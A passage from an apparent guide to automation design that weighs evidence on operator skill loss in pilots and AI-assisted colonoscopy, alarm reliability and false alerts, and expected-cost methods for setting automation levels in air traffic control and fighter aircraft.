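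Suppose a controller resolves 50 conflicts between aircraft in a week, of which 48 are routine and two are awkward. If a new tool takes over the 48, she loses nearly all her practice and keeps the two hardest cases. The routine conflicts had also shown her what usually works, which helped her recognise an awkward one. A reviewer who tests her on average traffic will overestimate how good a backup she is. The test cases should resemble the ones the tool is likely to leave to her.

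Skill loss counts against a design only if the plan for a failure depends on the skill. Hardly any driver can crank an engine by hand, for example, but this isn't a problem with the design of cars because drivers aren't expected to do it when the starter fails. The reviewer should therefore begin by listing, for each automated function, what the operator would have to do if it stopped, and how quickly.

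### Recovery in the telerobot study

Parasuraman and colleagues support their argument with an experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), reported in *Design of automation for telerobots and the effect on performance*. Participants moved hazardous materials in a simulation using a telerobot, a remotely controlled mechanical arm. After the automation malfunctioned, people performed better if they had been working at an intermediate level of decision automation than at a higher one. Kaber and his co-authors were assessing intermediate levels as an alternative to technology-centred design, and they measured performance, situation awareness and workload.

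This is a reason to consider intermediate levels, but it is weak evidence of skill loss. To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to measure it, keep people from practising for weeks or months, and measure it again. A simpler explanation for poor recovery in a laboratory is that people at the higher level knew less about what the arm was doing when it stopped. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment with the coloured boxes, recovery also differed between levels, although each trial lasted only ten minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget a skill. People who are new to a task may also never have learned to do it well by hand, in which case they have no such skill to lose.

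A reviewer can separate lost awareness from lost skill by testing each operator in two ways. In one session, the automation fails without warning. In the other, the reviewer announces in advance that the operator will work by hand and gives her time to study the traffic first. Suppose that a controller resolved 90 per cent of test conflicts before the tool arrived. A year later she resolves 75 per cent in the announced session and 60 per cent after a surprise failure. The first 15 points are probably lost skill, since she knew the situation and was ready. The other 15 reflect surprise and lost awareness, which a better display might reduce. More practice would help mainly with the first. (The figures are invented, and the comparison works only if the conflicts in all the sessions are equally hard.)

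### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a natural group for studying the effects of longer exposure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next.

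The researchers expected some skills to fade more than others without practice. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

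Casner's pilots first flew with different amounts of help. Their hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they missed 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes when flying by hand and 2 per cent with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, a busy phase in which they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the 16 said that they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make.)

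Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly, but none had practised it recently.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
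| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The first two rows show that nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment. They made errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

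Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made three instruments or systems fail. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong, but fewer responded properly. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, including all five who had not compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

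About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who let their minds wander lose them. That is possible, but the researchers measured thoughts and errors in the same few hours. A pilot who is generally inattentive, or was tired that day, would score badly on both without having lost any skill over the years.

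More fundamentally, nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with the automation, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. It shows that experienced pilots were poor at certain tasks, but the only evidence that they had once been better is their own reports of thorough early training. The conditions were also harsher than in a real cockpit, because the researchers had told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. The 1971 study has a proper baseline, but its pilots stopped flying altogether. Together the two studies make a reasonable case that cognitive flying skills fade without practice, but neither measures how much of that loss is due to automation.

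Pilots kept their hand-flying skills fairly well despite using an autopilot, which automates action. But they struggled to do the work of the flight management computer, which automates much of the analysis and some of the decisions. A high level of action automation may therefore cause less skill loss than the same level at an earlier stage, at least for people who first learned to control the machine well. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back that initial training.

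### Endoscopists and the polyp detector

A medical study from 2025 includes a record of performance before the automation arrived, which the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

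*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that began to use an AI polyp detector, which marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen, in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the equipment switched the detector on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared about three months before the detector arrived with about three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations while the doctors got used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

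| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, detector off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, detector on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before. An expert quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

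The detector automates only the first two stages. It judges that a spot looks like a polyp (information analysis) and directs the doctor's attention to it (information acquisition), and she decides whether to remove it. The 2000 paper's warning about skill concerned decisions. If the Polish result is real, a design that leaves every decision to the operator can still weaken her ability to find what she has to decide about, so the designer needs to test for skill loss at the information stages too.

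However, there are good reasons to doubt the deskilling explanation, and the strongest is in the last row of the table. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their rate with the detector on should have matched or exceeded the original 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

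One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered both later rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection still fell after adjusting for age and sex. But the records lacked the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients, so the adjustment may not have accounted for a change in who came.

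Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that AI looked better in earlier trials partly because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison arm worse at unaided detection too. If so, the detector made up for about half of what the Polish doctors had lost. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but a future one could by following centres without a detector over the same months, because a change in patients would affect those centres as well.

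The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression would explain why the groups with the highest initial rates fell most, but it would explain the overall fall only if the overall rate in the first period was unusually high.

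Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were found about as often as before, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

### Lost skill or a changed habit

Even if the detector did cause the fall, "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it, because the doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, the period was three months, and they still got plenty of practice, doing 47 per cent of their later examinations without the detector.

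Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. These results look more like complacency carried over into unaided work than like lost skill. The difference matters to a designer because a doctor who has stopped searching thoroughly may recover as soon as she sees her own results, whereas one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

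Other researchers disputed what the result means. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible, in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed that doctors were reallocating skill. With a reliable detector, doctors might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The letter's writers consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Their account is plausible, but it can't be tested with the Polish records, which don't even include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

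In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might learn to look for the computer's marks instead of for polyps. The Polish study had no trainees, so it can't address this. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view and presents the research as reassuring for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. Such learning is plausible because a detector that keeps pointing out polyps may teach a doctor what to look for. But the improvement is evidence against skill loss only if it also appears when the detector is off.

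### What a designer can do

The first precaution is to measure operators' unaided performance before the automation is introduced. This is easy while they still do the job by hand, and impossible afterwards. Without this baseline, the designer, like Casner and colleagues, will not know whether the errors they find are new.

Scheduled manual practice is the most obvious remedy, and decades of research on forgetting support it in general. The 1971 flying study suggests that hand-eye skills need thorough initial training and then occasional practice, while cognitive skills need more frequent practice, however well the person first learned them. Four months without practice was too long for the cognitive skills in that study, so a yearly refresher is probably not enough. Operators don't always need to practice on the real equipment, as Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based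 simulators can maintain such skills.

The content of the practice also matters. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. If so, the pilots learned to handle those failures but not to diagnose new ones, and a designer should vary the failures and not announce which one is coming.

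Designers can also run the automation at a lower level part of the time, so that operators practise during normal work. This preserves only the skills that operators actually use. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but the flight director still showed them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues conclude that this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. The Polish doctors did far more unaided work than any practice schedule would give them, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided days does not prevent it. Adaptive automation has kept controllers more vigilant within a session, but that is a different benefit from preserving a skill for years.

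Part-time manual work also worsens results when the automation is useful. Taken at face value, the Polish detection rates of 25.3 per cent with the detector on and 22.4 per cent with it off mean that doctors would miss adenomas in about 29 more patients for every 1,000 they examined with it off. A realistic simulator, where one exists, is a better place to practise.

Both letters recommend periods of practice with the AI off, and van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Neither letter reports a test of these measures. A separate audit is still sensible, because a combined figure could stay steady while unaided performance falls. However, an audit needs roughly 820 examinations before and another 820 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 76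 unaided examinations each over both periods, so a hospital can audit a large department this way but not an individual doctor.

For individual doctors, a test on recorded examinations with known polyps would be more efficient, because everyone sees the same cases and the hospital knows what they should find. The test measures how well a doctor recognizes polyps but not how well she moves the camera. She also knows she is being tested, so she may search harder than she does at work. If she does well on the recordings while her department's unaided detection rate is falling, the hospital should suspect a change of habit before it pays for retraining.

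Operators could also keep their skills by following the automation more actively. Flight crews are already supposed to check the computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own. A treatment program could wait for the doctor to enter her diagnosis before displaying its own. She would then practise on every patient, though this would take some extra time. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring, but their study didn't test whether it preserves skill. They also question how much people can improve at it, because it is hard to keep thinking about a machine that seldom fails.

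Before the system goes into service, the designer should also set the lowest unaided score at which the plan for a failure would still work. If operators fall below it despite practice, she can lower the level of automation or change the plan so that it no longer depends on them, for instance by having a specialist team on call that still does the work by hand every day.

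## Weighing reliability, the cost of errors and time pressure

The designer now checks her provisional level, or range of levels, against the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. She also has to consider time, because a person's decisions, even if better than the machine's, are of no use if they come too late.

### Why one reliability figure isn't enough

Engineers estimate reliability in several ways, for example by tracing how the failure of one part would affect the others. Parasuraman and colleagues consider these methods useful but warn designers to be sceptical of precise-looking results, such as a reliability of 0.997 or a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours.

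A reliability figure is an estimate of an average, and the designer also needs to know how much reliability varies around it. In a hypothetical example, a conflict detector gets 30 of 10,000 predictions wrong, so its overall reliability is 99.7 per cent. It makes 9,000 of those predictions in calm weather, with 3 errors, and 1,000 in storms, with 27 errors. Its reliability is therefore 99.97 per cent in calm weather but 97.3 per cent in storms. A controller who relies on the average will trust the detector too much in storms, when she may need it most.

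Testing can't remove all doubt about a system's reliability. Nobody can check a large program for every possible fault, especially faults that appear only when the program interacts with the system around it. Rare errors also take many trials to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a machine errs in fewer than 1 case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 consecutive error-free trials, and the result applies only to the kinds of case tested.

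Automation can fail even when the software runs as its designer intended, because the designer made an assumption that doesn't hold in the situation at hand. For example, the Conflict Probe, a tool for American air traffic controllers, predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, partly from flight plans. Its predictions can be wrong if a pilot leaves the planned route.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) assessed the tool for the US aviation regulator. It reports an analysis of Chicago traffic in which the tool's false-alarm rate was 12.6 per cent, or 5.3 per cent under rules that excluded encounters where a flight was well off its route. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the algorithm, but controllers still have to handle flights that stray.

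### How rare events produce false alerts

An accurate alarm can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds if the event it detects is rare. In this constructed example, 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is heading for a conflict. The alarm detects 99 per cent of conflicts (its hit rate) and also sounds for 2 per cent of the pairs that are not in conflict (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the results for 100,000 pairs.

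| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not in conflict | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alerts, or about 4.7 per cent, are true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a conflict once the alarm has sounded as hp / (hp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in conflict, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

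Detecting the last conflict would barely change the result, because the 1,998 false alerts would remain. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A designer can tell little about a detector of rare events from its overall reliability without also knowing the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and how common the events are. The alarm in the table gives the correct response for 98 per cent of pairs, but a broken alarm that never sounded would be correct for 99.9 per cent of them.

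The Conflict Probe shows the same pattern with real software. Rein and colleagues used data on about 17,000 encounters in recorded Washington traffic, in each of which two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other. Before any improvements, the best results were a hit rate of 91.6 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8.2 per cent, but only 10.5 per cent of alerts were valid. The tool's reliability was 91.8 per cent when cases where it correctly gave no alert counted as successes, and 10.4 per cent when those cases were left out.

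Neither reliability figure is obviously the right one. Counting every pair that the tool correctly ignored overstates its reliability, because controllers would never worry about many of those pairs. Leaving them all out ignores the cases where the tool correctly gave no alert about a pair that might have concerned a controller. Controllers can understand the number of false alerts for each true one more easily than either percentage, and changes to the algorithm could cut that number from about nine to four. The analysts had shifted flights in time to create enough conflicts to study, so the share of valid alerts could be different in ordinary traffic.

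### From false alerts to disuse

Parasuraman and colleagues are concerned about reliability partly because it affects trust. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong when she checks an alert may respond more slowly to later ones, ignore them or switch the alarm off. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and it can cancel the benefit of an alarm that detects nearly every real problem. If the controller in the constructed example ignores half of the alerts, she catches about 50 of the 100 conflicts, plus any others she notices herself.

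According to Rein and colleagues, controllers generally thought that the Conflict Probe gave too many false or nuisance alerts. The regulator was considering adding the alerts to the main radar display, where they would be harder to overlook but could also distract controllers from the traffic. Some false alerts may still be useful, since two aircraft that aren't in conflict now could be later. The designer should ask operators which false alerts they would want to keep before trying to remove them all.

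People can also make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave its answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity of 3 on a standard scale, which means it was right about 93 per cent of the time if it was equally good at recognising signals and their absence. The participants still did poorly with its help, and combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators did. Because a more accurate aid doesn't guarantee a proportionate improvement in joint performance, the designer has to measure how the person and machine perform together.

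### The 70 per cent threshold

A common rule of thumb is that an aid becomes useful at a reliability of about 70 per cent. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Rein and colleagues describe the review's method. It covered 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. Wickens and Dixon scored each of the 35 comparisons as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly harmed it, and zero if it made no significant difference.

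Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. On average, aids less reliable than that were more likely to harm performance than improve it.

The threshold comes only from studies in which people could see all the raw data with or without the aid and knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes. These studies therefore don't show whether the threshold holds for a system that hides the data or acts before anybody can check it.

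Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, scoring each result by the size of the difference rather than its statistical significance. Their crossover was at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original figure, but its confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the aids' effects. For example, an aid with 67 per cent reliability greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, while one with 60 per cent reliability greatly harmed performance in some conditions of a flight task.

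The evidence for a crossover is also narrow. All the negative effects in the second analysis came from two studies by one research group, using similar tasks. Without those studies, the data would not have shown a crossover. Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and most participants were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid with 80 or 90 per cent reliability might worsen their performance.

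Other experiments give different thresholds. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues put the break-even point at about 55 per cent reliability for recognising types of vehicle. An aid that was 70 per cent reliable helped their participants, and one that was 50 per cent reliable hindered them, though not significantly.

In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people monitored a system with alarms that missed some problems. Even the group whose alarm was 68.75 per cent reliable did better than people without one. But people in this group had to put more effort into dividing their attention, and did relatively worse on a second task they did at the same time. Whether such an alarm is above the threshold depends on whether the second task counts.

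People may also fail to notice that an aid's reliability has fallen below the threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) repeats the usual figure, stating that automation of the first two stages can improve on unaided performance even at 70 per cent reliability. That is true for some tasks, but 70 per cent is the estimated break-even point, so the average benefit at that reliability is zero.

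One experiment shows why the threshold depends on the consequences of errors. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot recommended light or heavy armour for each building. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds.

Suppose that half the buildings contain gunmen and the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not gunmen are present. (These two figures are invented.) When it reports an empty building, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen, so light armour takes an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds. The participant should wear heavy armour instead. She should also wear it when the robot reports gunmen, so the robot's advice never changes the best choice. The advice saves time only when the robot is right more than 80 per cent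 of the time.

Designers can treat reliability below 70 per cent as a reason to be suspicious of an aid, but should not treat reliability above that level as a reason to approve it.

### Putting a cost on errors

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. A 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 units both have a risk of 1. When the risk is low, they see little objection to a high level of decision automation, and having to approve every minor decision could keep the operator from more important work.

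*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often failures occur, how likely the person and the machine each are to miss one or raise a false alarm, and the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones. The designer then calculates the expected value of each arrangement, which is its average result over many cases. The same method can compare different modes of automation.

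In the simplest version, correct responses cost nothing. Let p be the probability of a failure, C the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. For any detector with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the expected cost is

pmC + (1 − p)fF.

For the constructed alarm above, p is 0.001, m is 0.01 and f is 0.02. Suppose that a controller working alone would miss 10 per cent of conflicts but raise false alarms for only 0.1 per cent of the other pairs. In every 1,000 pairs, the alarm then prevents an average of 0.09 misses but adds about 19 false alarms. It has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than about 211 times as much as a false alarm. If every miss led to a collision, the alarm's expected cost would be much lower than the controller's. If somebody else usually caught the missed conflicts in time, the alarm's expected cost might be higher.

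The method treats the miss and false-alarm rates as known and fixed. But people may respond differently after weeks of false alarms, so a designer who plans to show the machine's alerts to a controller needs the rates for the controller and machine working together. She also has to assign numerical values to harms that people may weigh very differently. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss alternatives to expected value. A hospital or airline might reasonably accept a slightly worse average outcome to avoid a design with a much worse possible outcome.

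Expected cost can also help a designer choose between levels of decision automation. In a hypothetical example, a computer recommends the wrong action in 1 per cent of cases. One design leaves the decision to the operator, who catches 90 per cent of the computer's errors but spends 2 units of effort on each case. In the other, the computer acts first and the operator can reverse the action. She catches only 50 per cent of the errors, but her effort is negligible.

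If an uncorrected error costs 1,000 units, the expected costs per case are:

- the operator decides: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 2 = 3;
- the computer acts first: 0.01 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 5.

The operator should therefore decide. If an error costs only 100 units, leaving the decision to her costs 2.1 units and automating it costs 0.5, so her effort is no longer worthwhile. The two designs cost the same when an error costs 500 units.

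The result also depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure. With an error cost of 1,000, leaving the decision to the operator is worthwhile only if she catches at least 70 per cent of the computer's errors. An operator who approves recommendations without checking them, as in the complacency tests, could easily catch fewer. Designers should measure this figure in their own tests and repeat the calculation with the lowest value consistent with the results.

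### When the operator can't respond in time

In the comparison so far, the operator always decides in time. Now suppose that she responds too late in 5 per cent of cases, while the computer never does, and that a late response does as much harm as an uncorrected error.

| Cost of an error | Operator decides, always in time | Operator decides, late in 5% of cases | Computer acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
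| 100 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 53.0 | 5.0 |

At an error cost of 1,000, the ranking reverses, and the operator's decisions cost an average of 53 units per case, against 5 for the computer. Raising the cost of an error further doesn't restore her advantage, because it also raises the cost of her delays. If she is late in more than about 0.4 per cent of cases, the computer has the lower expected cost at these catch rates, however much an error costs.

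In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues are generally cautious about automating risky decisions, but they accept a high level of automation when a person has too little time to respond. In their example, a nuclear reactor automatically lowers control rods into its core and shuts down if sensors detect certain serious problems, because engineers don't expect an operator to respond reliably in time.

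A shortage of time isn't enough to justify the exception, because the automatic action must also be fairly safe when it is unnecessary. Shutting down a healthy reactor interrupts the power supply and costs money, but leaves the plant in a safer state. MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also acted without waiting for the pilots, but when a faulty sensor triggered it, the software pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

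The designer should also check whether she can give the operator more time. American air traffic controllers have two systems for predicting conflicts between aircraft. Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's current speed and heading to predict conflicts two or three minutes ahead, while the Conflict Probe predicts them up to 20 minutes ahead. An earlier warning may let the designer leave the decision to the controller, but the prediction is less certain because the aircraft have more time to do something unexpected. The designer may therefore have to accept more false alerts to give the operator more time.

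### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Hard turns can drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain and make the pilot lose consciousness, leaving no time to act on a recommendation to pull up. When Parasuraman and colleagues placed automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 7 in 2000, they knew of it only as a proposal. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in late 2014.

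The system compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says in *Auto GCAS* that it does this at the last moment. Waiting that long lets pilots fly low on purpose without constant interruptions. The pilot doesn't have to trigger the manoeuvre, but can override it.

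A student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed training manoeuvre, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS began to recover the aircraft, and the student woke up in time to help pull out of the dive.

The F-35 version of Auto GCAS gives the pilot a little more opportunity to act. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a system that first prompts the pilot, takes over if there is no response and then gives control back. This keeps a conscious pilot involved while still protecting one who has lost consciousness.

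Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (August 2020), a sponsored article, gave nine saves and ten pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* page still gave 12 saves when it listed news from March 2026, so the total may be out of date.

The potential benefit is large because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article (Weber, 2024). The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over that fleet's service life. The US Navy also plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,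 EA-18s*.

The saves are good evidence for the time-critical exception, particularly where the pilot was unconscious. They are weaker evidence of the system's overall reliability, because they include only its successes. To calculate its expected cost, a designer would also need the number of crashes it failed to prevent, the number of times it took control unnecessarily and the hours flown with it switched on.

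## Setting a ceiling for each stage

The designer now has to use her test results to set a ceiling for each stage, the highest level of automation that the criteria allow. Parasuraman and colleagues generally advise that information automation can usually be high, while decision automation should stay low unless there is a good reason to raise it. A designer can apply this advice by asking six questions and following a rule about action.

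For information acquisition and information analysis, she asks:

1. Is the automation reliable?
2. Can the operator see the raw data?
3. Does the operator know how often the automation is wrong?

If all three answers are yes, a high level is acceptable. For decision selection, she asks:

4. Is the risk low, counting both the chance of an error and its cost?
5. Would a person have too little time to act?
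6. Is it certain that no person will ever have to take over?

Here, a yes to any of the three questions can justify a high level of automation. If all three answers are no, the ceiling is level 4, where the computer recommends one option and the human decides.

The ceiling for action implementation depends on how automated the decision stage is. If decisions are highly automated, a person should have to take a deliberate step before the machine carries them out. If action implementation is highly automated, the level of decision automation should stay low.

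### What the information questions protect

The three conditions for information automation work together. Even a reliable tool makes some errors, and the operator can catch them only if she can see the data. She also has to know the error rate to judge how often to check it. A controller who knows that a conflict detector does badly in storms can check its predictions more often during one.

When one of the answers is no, the designer can often fix the cause instead of lowering the level. If the display hides aircraft that the computer considers irrelevant, she can show them as dim symbols. If controllers don't know the error rate, she can train them with examples of the tool's mistakes. Poor reliability is harder to fix and may require a lower level, such as a detector that runs only when the controller asks.

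Answering yes to all three questions doesn't remove the risk of complacency. Most of the students in Warden and colleagues' study followed a wrong arrow despite a warning and a clear view of every object. A high level of information automation is acceptable because the operator still has a chance to notice an error before she decides, though she may miss it.

### Why the takeover question matters most

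Loss of situation awareness, complacency and skill loss do most of their harm when a person has to take over from the automation. These are three of the four human-performance criteria, and the evidence on them should have little weight if nobody will ever have to take over.

It also lies behind the other two exceptions. When the risk is low, a failed takeover does little damage. When there is too little time, a takeover would come too late to help, so the designer loses nothing by not planning for one. (As the previous section explained, the automatic action must also be fairly safe when it is unnecessary.)

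Full automation is acceptable in a passenger lift because the lift can fail into a safe state without anybody's help. Passengers never need to take over. If the controls fail, the lift stops and the people inside wait for an engineer. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so the designer of an air traffic control system has to explain who or what will keep the aircraft apart after a failure.

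Having a responsible person in the control room or cockpit doesn't settle how far to automate each stage. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written at the US Air Force's staff college, describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots, still trying to land, pushed against it with the controls. They didn't work out what the autopilot was doing, and the design at that time didn't let them override it by force. The aircraft pitched up until it stalled, and 264 people died.

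Olson calls the general problem a double bind, in which the operator is responsible for the outcome but lacks the authority to control it. A designer who relies on the operator to take over therefore has to show that the operator will notice when this is necessary, understand what the machine is doing and have working controls.

Parasuraman and colleagues place the burden of proof on the designer who wants highly automated decisions. If a person may ever have to take over, even in abnormal circumstances, the designer must show that the automation won't lead to complacency, skill loss or loss of situation awareness. A proposal for level 6 therefore falls back to level 4 if it is untested or supported only by a short demonstration in which nothing failed.

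This standard is hard to meet because the failures that matter are rare and skill takes months or years to fade. It is still reasonable, because the designer can run the tests before the system enters service. Without them, the operators would discover the problem during an emergency. The designer can also meet the standard by providing a backup that needs no person, such as a separate system that moves the traffic into a safe arrangement, but then she has to prove that the backup works.

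### A deliberate act before execution

The rule about action exists because people can catch errors between a decision and its execution, which Parasuraman and colleagues call error trapping. If a computer chooses an instruction and a person has to enter it by hand, she has time to read it and may notice that it makes no sense. If a single key accepts and executes the instruction, she can approve it without reading it properly.

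Evidence for this comes from data link, which sends air traffic control instructions to the cockpit as digital messages instead of speech. In some designs, the aircraft's computers load a message automatically once the pilot accepts it. In others, the pilot reads the message and enters the new altitude or route by hand.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) examined how automatic loading, time pressure and display design affect pilots' ability to detect a bad instruction. Some of the instructions were impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Olson later summarised a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same one, in which pilots whose clearances loaded automatically were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, these pilots were slower to respond because they were less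 aware of its current altitude, and some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault that didn't exist. Time pressure also made pilots significantly worse at detecting problems.

Manual entry made pilots more likely to catch the error beforehand and better able to recover when they missed it.

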